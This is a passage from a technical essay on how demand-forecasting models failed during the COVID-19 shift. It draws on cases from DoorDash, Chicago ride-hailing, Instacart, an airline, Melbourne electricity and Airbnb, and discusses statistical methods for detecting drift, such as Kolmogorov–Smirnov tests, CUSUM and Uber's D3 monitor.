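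The proof also does not cover gradient boosting, the method DoorDash has used to forecast demand. Boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the ones before. The sum can go somewhat beyond the training outcomes. But each tree has a limited number of leaves with fixed values, so the sum still has a minimum and a maximum, and it stops changing once an input passes the outermost split point. Other variants avoid this limit, including trees whose leaves contain sloping lines instead of constants and trees that set the parameters of a separate time series model. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) describes both and reports that forecasts from the second kind can extend beyond the training range.

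Averaging can also produce wrong forecasts within the range of the training data. *How DoorDash Improves Holiday Predictions via Cascade ML Approach* (Akkoyun and Danish, 2023) gives a simplified example in which a tree puts several holidays in one leaf because there are too few examples of each to separate them. The tree then predicts a 35% drop in orders for all of them, including Thanksgiving, when orders fall by 50%. A 35% drop is a reasonable forecast for a holiday, but it is too small for Thanksgiving. A tree with only a few weeks of lockdown data could similarly group those weeks with Christmas and other quiet days.

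### Intervals of the old width

The width of a prediction interval is usually calculated from past errors. When a forecast becomes unreliable, the interval therefore stays too narrow to alert users until the calculation includes enough new errors.

The small model's 80% interval extends 12.8 requests on either side of the forecast. If the standard deviation of its errors doubles from 10 to 20 while the centre of the forecast stays correct, the interval extends only 0.64 standard deviations on either side. For errors that follow a bell curve, it would then contain about 48% of actual values instead of 80%. A 95% interval would contain about 67%.

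Recalculating the prediction interval's width from recent errors helps only gradually. If a 100-day window contains 90 old days and 10 new ones, the estimated standard deviation rises from 10 to 11.4 and coverage from 48% to about 53%.

The effect is much stronger when the centre is wrong as well. After the fall to 30, the small model's interval runs from about 45 to 71. If the standard deviation is still 10, only about 6% of outcomes fall inside it. If the standard deviation has doubled, about 20% do, because some of the more scattered outcomes land in the interval. Coverage is therefore a poor guide to what has gone wrong, since here it rises as demand becomes less predictable.

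Intervals can fail in the same way even when they don't assume a bell curve. Conformal prediction sets an interval's width from the sizes of past errors, for instance at the size that 90% of them did not exceed. *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (Li, 2026) uses Australia's electricity market as a test case, which moved to five-minute settlement on 1 October 2021. A 90% interval set before the change and never updated covered 51.5% of the next 400 days. Li also kept the forecasting model fixed, so a shift in the centre of the errors may have contributed as much as a wider spread. The case is not typical of every rule change, as most of the nine announced breaks Li examined in power markets and at a central bank were too small for restarting the method to bring a detectable gain.

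An 80% interval can mislead even if its coverage over a whole quarter is right. If it covers 98% of outcomes on quiet days and 62% on busy ones, with equal numbers of each, its average coverage is exactly 80%, but it is too wide on half of the days and too narrow on the other half. Li likewise distinguishes the record of a finished period from the reliability of the next interval. A dispatcher needs the next interval to be reliable, which a good quarterly average does not guarantee.

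Intervals may also be too narrow without any sign of it in the central forecasts. In the Airbnb lead-time study, Katz compared two models whose central forecasts were about equally accurate, but one model's intervals had close to the intended coverage while the other's were well below it.

### Failures that look absurd

Some forecasts are obviously wrong before the outcome is known. A forecast of minus 40 trips is impossible, and a forecast of zero trips across a whole city on a Friday evening would make someone check for a broken data feed. Such forecasts tend to come from faulty inputs or from methods that extend a recent change, whereas the four mechanisms above keep forecasts close to past values.

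To show the difference, the table compares the small model with a rule that Hendry analyses, which forecasts that the next change will equal the last one. Both are used to forecast one week ahead for a series that falls from 100 to 30 in a single week.

| Week after the order | Actual requests | Small model | Repeat the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 58 | −40 |
| 3 | 30 | 58 | 30 |
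| 4 | 30 | 58 | 30 |

In the second week, the rule extends the fall of 70 and gives an impossible number, so anyone who saw it would step in. From the third week it is exactly right, because the last change was zero and the rule doesn't use an old average. The small model's forecasts are always wrong, but none is impossible. Hendry gives a similar explanation for why such crude rules succeed in practice, which is that they fail when the break happens and then adjust quickly. Their disadvantage is that they also extend every random fluctuation.

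How an analyst sets up the calculation can determine whether a wrong forecast looks plausible. On a logarithmic scale, the same rule repeats the percentage change and forecasts 9 requests in the second week, which is still far too low but possible. Software that replaces negative forecasts with zero, or with the lowest count on record, would also hide the most obvious sign of failure without making the forecast accurate.

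Instability over time can also be a sign that assumptions have failed, even when each forecast is believable. Katz reports that when Airbnb refitted its pooled model with pandemic data, the estimates swung from quarter to quarter because the model combined markets that no longer belonged together. The team took this as evidence that the model's structure was wrong, not just its estimates. A search found no study of how often forecasting models fail visibly and how often they fail while still producing believable forecasts.

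### When lag features are enough

A model with lag features receives the new level of demand as an input and can recover without intervention. Its average miss one week ahead is (1 − a) times the shift, where a is the weight on last week's count, so the miss shrinks as a approaches one. After a fall of 70, a model with a weight of 0.6 misses by 28 one week ahead and by 61 four weeks ahead. With a weight of 0.9, the misses are 7 and 24. With a weight of one, the model is the seasonal naive forecast. The old average drops out of the formula, and both misses average zero once demand has settled.

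The protection makes forecasts less accurate in ordinary times. If the true weight is 0.6, repeating last week's count makes the typical error about 12% larger. An analyst who chooses the weight from years of stable data will therefore settle on 0.6, and every backtest on those years will support that choice.

Refitting on data that include the break can raise the weight automatically. Castle and colleagues fitted a simple lag model to monthly British GDP for 2019 and 2020, a period that included the largest fall on record. The model fitted those two years very poorly, but its one-month-ahead forecasts from January 2021 to June 2022 were good. They argue that the model could follow the change in level only if the estimated weight moved towards one, which removed most of the influence of the old average. A version with extra terms for the lockdown months fitted the past much better but forecast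 worse.

DoorDash's demand model used demand from earlier days as inputs, known as lag features. Cai (2020), in *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19*, reports that the model severely underpredicted orders when restrictions began, but then adapted to some extent and its performance recovered. The lag features probably helped, though Cai does not isolate their effect. The recovery was incomplete, since in a later three-week test the old model was within its target range 67% of the time, compared with 95% for a retrained model. The retrained model also had a longer training history and redesigned inputs, so the gap does not measure how much error lag features alone leave uncorrected.

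Cai's team also found that lag features can cause errors in the opposite direction after refitting. Models trained on pandemic data had learned from a period of rapid growth that demand tends to exceed its recent level, so they continued to forecast above past demand and often predicted too much. The team kept the lag features because removing them made the forecasts worse.

Recent counts also help less with long-range forecasts. Next Friday's forecast can use last Friday's count, but a forecast for eight weeks ahead has to use the model's own earlier forecasts, which by then have returned most of the way to the old average. In April 2021, a one-year lag would have given the model demand from the first lockdown, long after conditions had changed again. Akkoyun and Danish describe a similar problem over a shorter period at DoorDash, where a simple model carried the extreme changes of a holiday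 over into the following weeks.

A high weight on the latest count is right only if the change lasts. Suppose a snowstorm cuts one Friday's requests from 100 to 30, and demand is back at 100 a week later. The model with a weight of one forecasts 30 and misses by 70, while the small model forecasts 58 and misses by 42. In the first week after a fall, the count alone doesn't show whether the cause is a storm or a lockdown.

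## How large were the errors, and did they end when demand recovered?

The closest public substitute for Uber's own forecasts in 2020 is a test on Chicago's ride-hailing records. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Spatiotemporal Travel Demand with Probabilistic Graph Neural Networks*, trained neural networks on data from August 2019 to mid-February 2020 and used them, without retraining, to forecast four two-week periods of 2020. The best model in each period had an average error of 25% in early March, 133% in the second half of March, 54% in early summer and 47% in October. The worst of the four models had an error of 198% in the second half of March.

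These results show how one reasonable kind of model performed in a city where Uber operated. They do not measure Uber's own errors, because the researchers built the networks themselves and Chicago's records are not specific to Uber.

The networks forecast the number of trips in each 15-minute period for 59 busy census tracts. Their inputs included trips in the previous hour and a half, trips at the same time a week earlier, train and bus use, and the weather. The most recent trip counts would reflect the new level of demand within hours.

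### How much of the error was chance?

Wang and colleagues calculated the percentage error by dividing the average miss by the average number of trips. The best model missed by 5.7 trips on average in early March and by 3.0 in late March, while average demand fell from about 23 trips to about 2.2. The percentage error therefore rose more than fivefold, even though the average miss roughly halved.

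Small counts are also harder to forecast in percentage terms, even for someone who knows the true average. If riders order cars independently of each other, the typical gap between the count and its average grows only with the square root of that average. The "chance alone" column below applies this rule (the Poisson distribution) to the average demand in each period. These figures are rough because they treat all tracts and hours as equally busy, and real counts varied more than the rule implies.

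| Period in 2020 | Average trips | Error of best model | Error from chance alone | Coverage of 95% intervals, four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–15 March | 23 | 25% | 17% | 93–97% |
| 16–29 March | 2.2 | 133% | 54% | 88–97% |
| 22 June–5 July | 5.2 | 54% | 35% | 90–94% |
| Two weeks in October | 8.4 | 47% | 28% | 89–94% |

The best model's error was about 1.5 times the chance level before the lockdown, 2.5 times in late March, 1.5 times in early summer and 1.7 times in October. By this comparison, outdated patterns caused most of their added error in the first weeks. Most of the later increase over 25% occurred because demand was still low. A dispatcher would have had trouble with a 47% error whatever its cause, but retraining could have removed only part of it.

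Because of Chicago's privacy rule, the tract-level data for late March also leave out many trips from quiet tracts. Some forecasts of trips that did take place may therefore have been counted as errors.

These networks calculate a new interval width for every forecast and can widen the interval when recent demand is far from last week's. This could explain why the coverage column seems to contradict the earlier finding that prediction intervals stay too narrow after a break. One model's intervals averaged 31 trips wide before the lockdown, or 1.3 times average demand. In late March they were 13 trips wide, or almost six times average demand at the time. An interval from 0 to 13 will usually contain the outcome in a tract with two trips, but it doesn't help much in deciding how many drivers to send there.

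Checking how often outcomes fall within a 95% interval also tests only the two ends of the predicted distribution. When Wang and colleagues compared the whole distribution with the outcomes, their measure of calibration error rose from 0.02–0.03 in early March to 0.11–0.29 in late March. By October, the error was close to its earlier value for only one of the four ride-hailing models. Their conclusion that the uncertainty predictions stayed accurate holds for the outer limits of the intervals but overstates accuracy for the rest of the distribution.

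Public transport forecasts had a similar range of outcomes, and how quickly their errors fell depended partly on the choice of model. *Share, Collaborate, Benchmark* (Caicedo and González, 2023) compared several models of transit demand during the pandemic. The error of one neural network settled at about 0.12 within a month and a half, while other models still had higher errors a year later. The error measure takes the arctangent of each percentage error, which stops a few near-zero counts from dominating the average. For small errors it is almost the same as the percentage error, so 0.12 is roughly 12%.

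Researchers have since used the pandemic months to test models that update themselves. *Learning from Yesterday's Error* (2026) trains models on hourly taxi and bicycle trips in New York, Chicago and other cities from January to November 2019, then tests them on trips from January to June 2020. The test period includes more than two months of fairly normal demand before the collapse, so an average error over the whole period would understate the error in late March. The paper also excludes areas that average fewer than two trips, where percentage errors would be largest.

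### Groceries and airline extras

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, sends shoppers to stores to collect customers' orders. It uses a machine learning model to estimate the chance that each product will be in stock. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that a measure of how many items shoppers found fell from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March 2020. Customers had begun to stockpile toilet paper, hand sanitiser, eggs and other goods that they used to buy only occasionally.

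Vanian does not define the measure exactly. If it is the share of ordered items that shoppers found, the share they did not find rose from 7% to 39%. Empty shelves alone would not have caused this, because a model that correctly predicted which shelves were empty would have marked those products as unavailable, and fewer customers would have ordered them.

Instacart's engineers shortened the training data from several weeks to at most ten days. They also adjusted the model's settings and recalculated the chance for each product every hour instead of every three hours. By 9 June the measure was back to about 85%, a recovery of three quarters of the loss. Shoppers would still have failed to find 15 items in 100, about twice as many as before the pandemic. Protests after the police killing of George Floyd had meanwhile changed shopping patterns again and closed some stores.

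The share of items that shoppers find depends on a business decision as well as on the model, so a rise in it doesn't prove that the forecasts have improved. In *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic*, Instacart explains that it doesn't show a product as available if its estimated chance of being in the store is below a set threshold. Suppose that half of the products have a 95% chance of being in the store, the other half have a 65% chance, and customers order equally from both groups. Shoppers will find 80% of the items. If the company raises the threshold and hides the second group, shoppers will find 95% with the same model, but customers will have half as many products to choose from.

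Instacart uses such thresholds after a sudden change because its models need many new observations before they adapt. It can set different thresholds for particular retailers, places and types of product without retraining the models. The problem has returned on a smaller scale, with cancellations due to missing items rising again during floods in New York and during shortages of baby formula and tampons. Because the business depends on so many local supply chains, errors can recur even after national demand returns to normal.

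An airline's model failed more completely. The airline set prices using the model's estimates of which customers would buy extras such as a chosen seat. *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (Garg, Shukla and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model's performance fell from 75% in training, on data from March to December 2019, to 50% in use. The text does not name the measure, but the accompanying graph shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen buyer higher than a randomly chosen non-buyer. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, so if the 50% is an AUC, the model could no longer tell buyers from non-buyers.

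The model must have become worse at ranking customers, because a general fall in purchases would not have affected the ranking. If every customer had become half as likely to buy, the model's probabilities would have been too high, but it would have ranked customers as well as before. Garg and colleagues found evidence of two causes. Customers with the same characteristics as before were buying differently, which is concept drift. The characteristics had also changed, with more people travelling alone, one way and at short notice. When customers are more alike, a model has less information to rank them by.

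The team had tested the model with cross-validation, which splits the training data into parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the others. All of the data came from 2019. Garg and colleagues proposed checking for a shift before each price calculation and, if there is one, reweighting the data, using separate models or falling back on expert rules. They left comparing these fixes to future work, so their results do not show how much of the lost performance the airline could recover.

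### Electricity in Melbourne

Melbourne had two long lockdowns in 2020, from 23 March to 30 May and from 2 August to 27 October, which makes it possible to check whether errors ended when restrictions did. In *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19*, Prabowo, Chen and colleagues (2023) forecast hourly electricity use for 13 groups of buildings near the city centre. They trained every model on the first three months of each record. Some models then stayed fixed, while others adjusted slightly after every new hour of data.

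The table shows the average error for two of the groups. The fixed model is a neural network for group 9 and a set of boosted trees for group 11. The updated model is FSNet, a network designed to adapt to new data without catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what it learned from old data.

| Average error in kWh | Group 9, fixed | Group 9, updated | Group 11, fixed | Group 11, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
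| Before the first lockdown | 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| First lockdown | 25.7 | 2.3 | 21.2 | 2.2 |
| Between lockdowns | 11.2 | 3.6 | 20.0 | 2.2 |
| Second lockdown | 22.4 | 1.9 | 23.0 | 1.7 |
| After the second lockdown | 8.4 | 4.3 | 16.5 | 2.4 |

In group 9, the fixed model's errors rose and fell with the restrictions, although they never quite returned to the old level. In group 11, they stayed high. Even after the second lockdown, the average miss was 16.5 kWh, in buildings that used an average of only 27 kWh an hour over the whole record. The buildings are a mix of homes, offices and shops, and their owners are anonymous, so outsiders can't check why the two groups differ. The records end in December 2020, too early to show whether the errors in group 11 lasted.

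Both fixed models also received counts from pedestrian sensors across the city, which directly recorded the empty streets. The models still forecast poorly, probably because their three months of training data included no streets that empty, so they had to extrapolate.

Regular updating kept the errors small, and in nine of the 13 groups the best model's errors were largest before the first lockdown. Prabowo and colleagues conclude that lockdowns were easier to forecast than normal periods if the model kept learning. This is partly because electricity use varied less during lockdowns. As in Chicago, however, absolute errors tend to shrink when the quantity being forecast shrinks, so lockdowns would look less easy to forecast if the errors were measured as percentages.

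For Group 8, a fixed neural network had an average error of 12 kWh before the first lockdown, compared with 45 kWh for the much simpler method of copying the value from a week earlier. Within weeks, the network had become less accurate than copying, with an error of 87 kWh during the lockdown against 57 kWh. The same network with hourly updates had an error of 16 kWh.

Updating did not always help. For group 8, a linear model with hourly updates had identical errors to its fixed version, reaching 107 kWh between the lockdowns. Prabowo and colleagues chose the size of each adjustment using one month of data from before the pandemic, when there was little to adapt to. A very small adjustment may have looked best in that month but been too small to help later.

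Two features of the test limit what a grid operator can learn from it. Three months of training data do not cover all seasons, so some of the fixed models' errors may come from the weather. The researchers also restricted each forecast to the range between the lowest and highest values of the period, which a forecaster in March 2020 would not have known.

### Airbnb's bookings recovered before their timing did

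The tests in Chicago and Melbourne end in 2020, before demand had fully recovered, but Airbnb, the short-term rental company, has published evidence from later years. Katz's *What COVID did to our forecasting models* reports that total bookings had largely recovered by late 2021, but the distribution of lead times, the gaps between booking and travel, had not. Guests booked closer to their trips than before the pandemic, and long lead times were still less common at the end of 2022.

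Airbnb earns its fee when the guest travels, so to forecast revenue it has to predict both how many bookings guests will make and when the trips will take place. Its older models learned the two together. During the pandemic both changed at once, as regions closed, reopened and closed again, and the models could not separate a surge in bookings from a change in timing. Cancellations also became harder to predict.

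Airbnb's solution was to forecast the number of bookings and the lead times separately, and then multiply them. If B(t) is the number of bookings made in month t and pₖ(t) is the share of them for travel k months later, then

trips in month t = B(t) · p₀(t) + B(t − 1) · p₁(t − 1) + B(t − 2) · p₂(t − 2) + …

An invented example shows why outdated shares can be hard to notice. Suppose 40% of guests used to travel in the month of booking, 30% one month later and 30% two months later. The shares are now 60%, 25% and 15%. Guests make 1,000 bookings every month, except in July, when they make 2,000. The company forecasts the bookings perfectly but still uses the old shares.

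| Month | Bookings | Forecast trips | Actual trips | Forecast minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| July | 2,000 | 1,400 | 1,600 | −200 |
| August | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,250 | +50 |
| September | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,150 | +150 |
| October | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The errors add up to zero. They disappear in months when recent bookings have been steady and return with each new peak or trough. A company with strongly seasonal bookings will therefore keep getting the timing of its revenue wrong even after bookings fully recover, though its annual total will look fine.

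Airbnb measured how far lead times had moved by adding up the absolute differences between the current shares and those of January 2019. In four large American cities, this distance jumped at the start of the pandemic, then fell partway back and levelled off. It was larger for guests from abroad, who also returned to their old habits more slowly. The evidence for this pattern is the four-city analysis, which Katz and two colleagues published in a tourism journal in 2025. Two of the charts in Katz's post, including the month-by-month chart of lead times, only illustrate the pattern, because they use simulated or synthetic data.

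Also, the share of stays of 28 nights or more nearly doubled during the pandemic and remained above its 2019 level years later, though Katz's working paper reports almost no change in the Asia-Pacific region.

### Sudden steps and gradual transitions

Airbnb first tried to repair the lead-time model with dummy variables, which are on-off inputs like the lockdown variable L(t). Katz writes that these variables fitted past data well but produced poor forecasts. Airbnb had to add a new variable for each lockdown, reopening and virus variant, and estimate each one's effect from new data.

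The replacement describes the shift with a direction, a size and a speed. The direction specifies which lead times gain share and which lose it, and the size determines how much. The speed comes from an S-shaped curve, called a logistic gate, that rises from 0 to 1. Up to the last month before the break the gate is exactly 0, and after that it is

w(t) = [σ(κ(t − τ)) − σ(−κτ)] / [1 − σ(−κτ)], where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

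Here t is the number of months since February 2020, τ sets when the transition happens, and κ sets how quickly it happens. With τ = 2 and κ = 1, for example, the model applies 17% of the full shift in March, 43% in April, 69% in May and 95% by July. When κ is large, the curve is almost a sudden step. Because the curve continues into the future, the model can forecast the rest of a transition that is still under way.

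In the working paper, Katz tested three versions on real data from four world regions. The first had no term for the pandemic, the second had a dummy variable that switched on in March 2020 and stayed on, and the third had the gradual transition. He refitted all three at the start of each month from July 2020 to January 2021 and forecast the shares of ten lead times. The main error measure, the Aitchison distance, compares ratios between shares, so doubling a small share counts about as much as doubling a large one.

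| | No break | Sudden step | Gradual transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, one month ahead | 1.209 | 0.932 | 0.921 |
| Average miss per share, one month ahead | 2.3 points | 1.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Coverage of 80% intervals, one month ahead | 53.6% | 66.1% | 79.6% |
| Distance, six months ahead | 1.067 | 0.664 | 0.768 |
| Coverage of 80% intervals, six months ahead | 43.8% | 56.3% | 75.0% |

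The coverage figures of 53.6% and 79.6% come from different models over the same months, so they do not show coverage before and after the pandemic, or before and after a fix to a deployed model.

In the central forecasts, the single dummy variable achieved 96% of the gradual model's reduction in distance one month ahead and was clearly better six months ahead. Dummy variables did much better here than the post suggests because the post describes a series of separate dummies, while the working paper tested one that stays on and so has a defined value in the future. By six months ahead, most of the transition was over, and a constant shift described the change well.

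The gradual model has better intervals. Katz attributes the step model's narrow intervals to its assumption that the whole shift happened at once. The gradual model also allows for uncertainty about how the transition will continue. For a finance team deciding how much cash to hold, better intervals may be worth more than a slightly better central forecast.

The post says the error fell by 31% in its text, but by 24% in a table caption. The working paper supports 24%, since its error falls from 1.209 to 0.921, or 23.8%. The 31% figure probably comes from an earlier version, whose abstract gave a distance of 0.83 for the gradual model, 31% below 1.209. That abstract also gave 71% coverage for a competing model, the same figure the post's text gives for the dummy-variable model.

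The one-month results come from 28 forecasts, seven for each region, and the pandemic affected all four regions at once. The six-month results come from eight forecasts. There are no results for March to June 2020 because fitting the gradual model requires several months of data after a break. The test ends in January 2021, so it does not show how the model performed in late 2021, when bookings had recovered but lead times had not.

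The gradual model did less well on the length of stays, where part of the change reversed. Its curve can only rise, so it cannot represent a reversal. The model with a single dummy variable had a smaller error, 0.212 against 0.247, and both models had adequate coverage. Extra flexibility can also increase error. When Katz let each lead time's past influence all the others, which added 144 parameters, the one-month error on lead times rose to 1.461, which was worse than the error of the model that ignored the pandemic.

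### Which errors companies publish

A small lasting error can eventually do as much damage as a large sudden one. As an invented example, suppose a company forecasts 1,000 trips a day in a city and only 300 take place. If it corrects the forecast after two weeks, the misses add up to 9,800 trips. Now suppose demand returns to 1,000 a day, but the company expects 50 of those trips at the wrong time or place. These misses reach the same total after 28 weeks, and they continue until someone finds the cause. The harm from each miss will differ between the two cases. People are much more likely to investigate the first error, because everyone at the company knows something has happened.

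The published cases are a poor basis for estimating how common either kind of error was. Instacart, Airbnb and DoorDash described their failures together with a repair, and the Instacart and Airbnb posts both end by inviting readers to apply for jobs. A company has less reason to write about a model it abandoned or an error it never explained. Detecting Airbnb's error required years of data on lead times and a team that looked for a change after total bookings had returned to normal. Other companies may have had similar errors without measuring them.

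The errors companies report may be larger or smaller than their typical errors. Companies may choose their most dramatic failures to make the repair look more impressive, or leave out the ones that would worry investors. The academic tests avoid this problem because Chicago publishes its trip records and anyone can repeat the calculation. But the errors in these tests may be larger than a company's would have been, because the researchers left the models alone for months to see what would happen, while a company's staff would probably have stepped in.

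## Can the operator detect the failure from its own data?

A company that runs a forecasting model can check the model's inputs, its forecasts, and the eventual outcomes. Inputs and forecasts are available immediately, but the company can detect a failure from them only if the inputs have changed. Outcomes show the errors directly, but for some forecasts they aren't known until months later.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

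A test on inputs measures whether recent inputs could plausibly have come from the same distribution as the training data. For a single numerical input, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Let F_old(z) be the share of training values at or below z, and F_new(z) the same share for recent values. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

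Suppose the input is last Friday's request count at 6 p.m., collected from many zones. If 20% of the training counts and 65% of the recent counts are at or below 60, and no other cutoff gives a wider gap, D is 0.45. If the distribution has not changed, D exceeds about 1.36 · √((n + m)/(n · m)) in 5% of samples, where n and m are the numbers of old and new counts. For 1,000 old and 50 new counts, that limit is 0.20, so a D of 0.45 is strong evidence of a change.

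Such a test can detect covariate shift and faulty records once enough new inputs have arrived. It misses any change that leaves the inputs unchanged. Testing each input separately also misses changes in how the inputs combine, such as rain now falling mostly on Fridays.

The limit for statistical significance shrinks as the samples grow, so in a large company almost any difference is significant. In *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022) monitored three sets of retail sales forecasts at IBM. Both the inputs and the forecasts had drifted significantly, but the forecasts remained as accurate as before. The smallest data set covered roughly 332,000 combinations of product and location. With two samples of that size, a gap of a third of a percentage point is enough to be significant.

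The formula also assumes independent observations, but demand in one hour resembles demand in the hour before. A week in December will differ from a full year of training data even if nothing has broken. An operator can reduce this seasonal difference by comparing December with earlier Decembers, if the records go back that far.

### Comparing new forecasts with old ones

The operator can use the same statistic to compare this week's forecasts with earlier ones. Each forecast combines all the inputs into one number and gives little weight to inputs that hardly matter, so the operator runs fewer tests and investigates fewer irrelevant changes.

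Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, found an advantage for this approach in image recognition. They altered sets of images in many ways, such as rotating them or adding noise, and tried to detect the changes. With 100 altered images, tests on the model's outputs detected 47% of the shifts, compared with 36% for tests on the raw pixels. When only a tenth of the images were altered, the output tests detected 25% of shifts from 100 images and 54% from 1,000. The advantage may be smaller in forecasting, because their model returned a probability for each of ten categories, which is more information than a single demand forecast contains.

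A test on forecasts cannot detect anything absent from the inputs, because the model calculates the forecasts from them. It can also miss changes that do appear in the inputs. The regression tree described earlier forecasts 75 requests whether last Friday's count was 55 or 5, so a test on its forecasts would not detect that further drop in demand.

Rabanser and colleagues also showed that a real shift can be harmless. Their tests detected a difference between the standard training and test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training images lean slightly to the right. The difference was clearly statistically significant but did not reduce the model's accuracy.

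### Testing the errors

Once outcomes are known, the operator can test the forecast errors directly. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives a simple rule for medical models, which is to raise an alarm when performance falls below its earlier level by more than a fixed margin. This rule detects large failures, but small errors in the same direction may never exceed the margin in any one period.

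A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test adds such errors up. Let e(t) be the outcome minus the forecast, and σ the usual standard deviation of the errors. To watch for forecasts that are too high, start with C = 0 and after each outcome calculate

C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) − e(t)/σ − k)

The test raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. The allowance k, often 0.5, keeps ordinary errors from accumulating. A second sum, with the sign of e(t) reversed, is used to detect forecasts that are too low.

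In the small model, σ is 10. When a stay-at-home order cuts Friday's requests from 100 to 30, the error is −70 and C jumps to 6.5 on the first Friday, past a limit of 5. If a slower change makes the forecasts 10 requests too high, C grows by an average of 0.5 a week and takes about ten weeks to reach the limit. The test can detect both a sudden break and a lasting bias, whichever part of P(X,Y) has changed, but it doesn't identify the cause. It can miss errors that become more spread out without becoming biased. To detect those, the operator would have to track squared errors or the coverage of the prediction intervals. An error test also depends on accurate outcomes, and counts of completed trips leave out unmet demand.

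How long the operator waits to check a forecast depends on what it predicts. Uber knows within minutes how long a car took to cross a road segment. Eck and colleagues had to wait seven days, because their models predicted average sales over a week. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans.

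For short-range demand forecasts, testing the inputs is no faster than checking the forecast errors. The operator knows the error of −70 on the first Friday evening, but the lag feature doesn't fall until the following week. Input tests are more useful for a forecast three months ahead, because the operator has to wait three months for the outcome. The operator can also check the errors of shorter-range forecasts from the same model, but after a location shift these may be smaller than the three-month errors, as they are in the small model.

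### Two situations with identical inputs

The small model would make the same forecast at noon on an ordinary Friday and on a Friday when a stay-at-home order has just taken effect. On both days, the hour of the week is the same, last Friday's count was 100, and no rain is expected, so the model forecasts 100. The actual count will be about 100 on the ordinary Friday and about 30 on the Friday with the order.

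Any check that uses only the inputs and the forecast performs the same calculation on the same numbers, so it gives the same result. More generally, if P(X) is the same in two situations and only P(Y|X) differs, the check raises an alarm equally often in both, however large the sample and whatever statistic it uses. A check that detected 90% of such lockdowns would also raise an alarm on 90% of ordinary Fridays.

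*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that even with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, you can't calculate an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy unless some assumption about the shift leaves only one possible P(Y|X). Classifiers choose between categories, but the same reasoning applies to demand forecasts because their average error also depends on P(Y|X).

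Solozobov tested the point on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, an American lender. When he changed which borrowers defaulted but not their characteristics, none of his four monitoring measures changed at all. He describes this as a check on the problem's structure, and no other result was possible.

An operator who can't wait for outcomes can add an input, such as the date of a government order taken from the news, which would distinguish the two Fridays. But before the first lockdown, neither this date nor the lockdown variable L(t) could have shown how much demand would fall.

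The alternative is to assume that the shift is a covariate shift, meaning here that the relation between rain and requests hasn't changed. Suppose that the small model's average miss was 20 requests in rainy hours and 8 in dry ones, and that a tenth of the hours were rainy, so the overall average miss was 9.2. If a fifth of the hours are now rainy, the operator can expect an average miss of 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 8 = 10.4 without waiting for any outcomes. Statisticians call this method importance weighting.

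Now suppose the weather is the same as before, but the data feed starts recording half of the rainy hours as dry. The forecasts get worse, because the model doesn't account for the rain in those hours. But the recorded share of rainy hours falls to 5%, so the same calculation gives an average miss of 8.6, and the operator would conclude that the forecasts had improved.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, using a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. In one scenario, customers actually used the service less. In the other, a simulated fault replaced half the customers' activity records with zeros. They then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, without using the new outcomes.

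| Average error of the estimated F1 score | Customers less active | Records faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing has changed | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Assume customers have changed | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Assume only the records have changed | 0.41 | 0.05 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption held and worse than no adjustment when it didn't. Leest and colleagues propose recording what happens inside the data pipeline, such as whether the software found each customer's records and how old those records were. The next step is to reproduce any identified fault on old data with known outcomes. In their main experiments, they assumed that the operator had already identified the fault.

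*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, meant to raise an alarm only for harmful shifts. It generates many variants of a classifier that all fit its training data. If the variants disagree with the original more than usual on new inputs, the training data probably don't determine the right answer for those inputs. The researchers prove that the method detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones, given certain assumptions about the shift. It would not help on the first Friday of a lockdown, because the inputs would be ordinary and every variant would make its usual Friday predictions.

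### Uber's drift monitor

A drift monitor is a program that raises an alert when statistics of a model's data move outside expected limits. Uber's *D3* (2023) describes one, the Dataset Drift Detector, which the company designed after analysing its 2022 data incidents.

Uber trains its fare models on how riders respond to fare components such as surge charges and tolls. In one incident, an experiment changed how the app recorded fares, and one component went missing from 10% of sessions in key American cities. A data scientist noticed after 45 days. Uber estimated from simulations that an incident of this size would cost it millions of dollars in revenue. On average, incidents in which only part of the data was missing took five times as long to detect as outright failures of the data pipeline.

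D3 works on the columns of a data table, for example the surge charge in each session. It proceeds in three steps:

- A first job calculates daily statistics for the past 90 days, such as the percentage of missing values, the median, or the number of distinct values.
- Each day, another job calculates the same statistics for the latest day and uses the history to predict the range in which they should fall.
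- If a statistic falls outside a somewhat wider range, D3 alerts the staff responsible for the data.

The range comes from a forecasting model, by default Prophet, an open-source program from Meta that fits a trend and repeating seasonal patterns. D3 therefore relies on the statistics continuing to follow their past patterns. Ninety days contain about 13 Fridays and at most one New Year's Eve, which is enough to learn a weekly pattern but not a yearly one.

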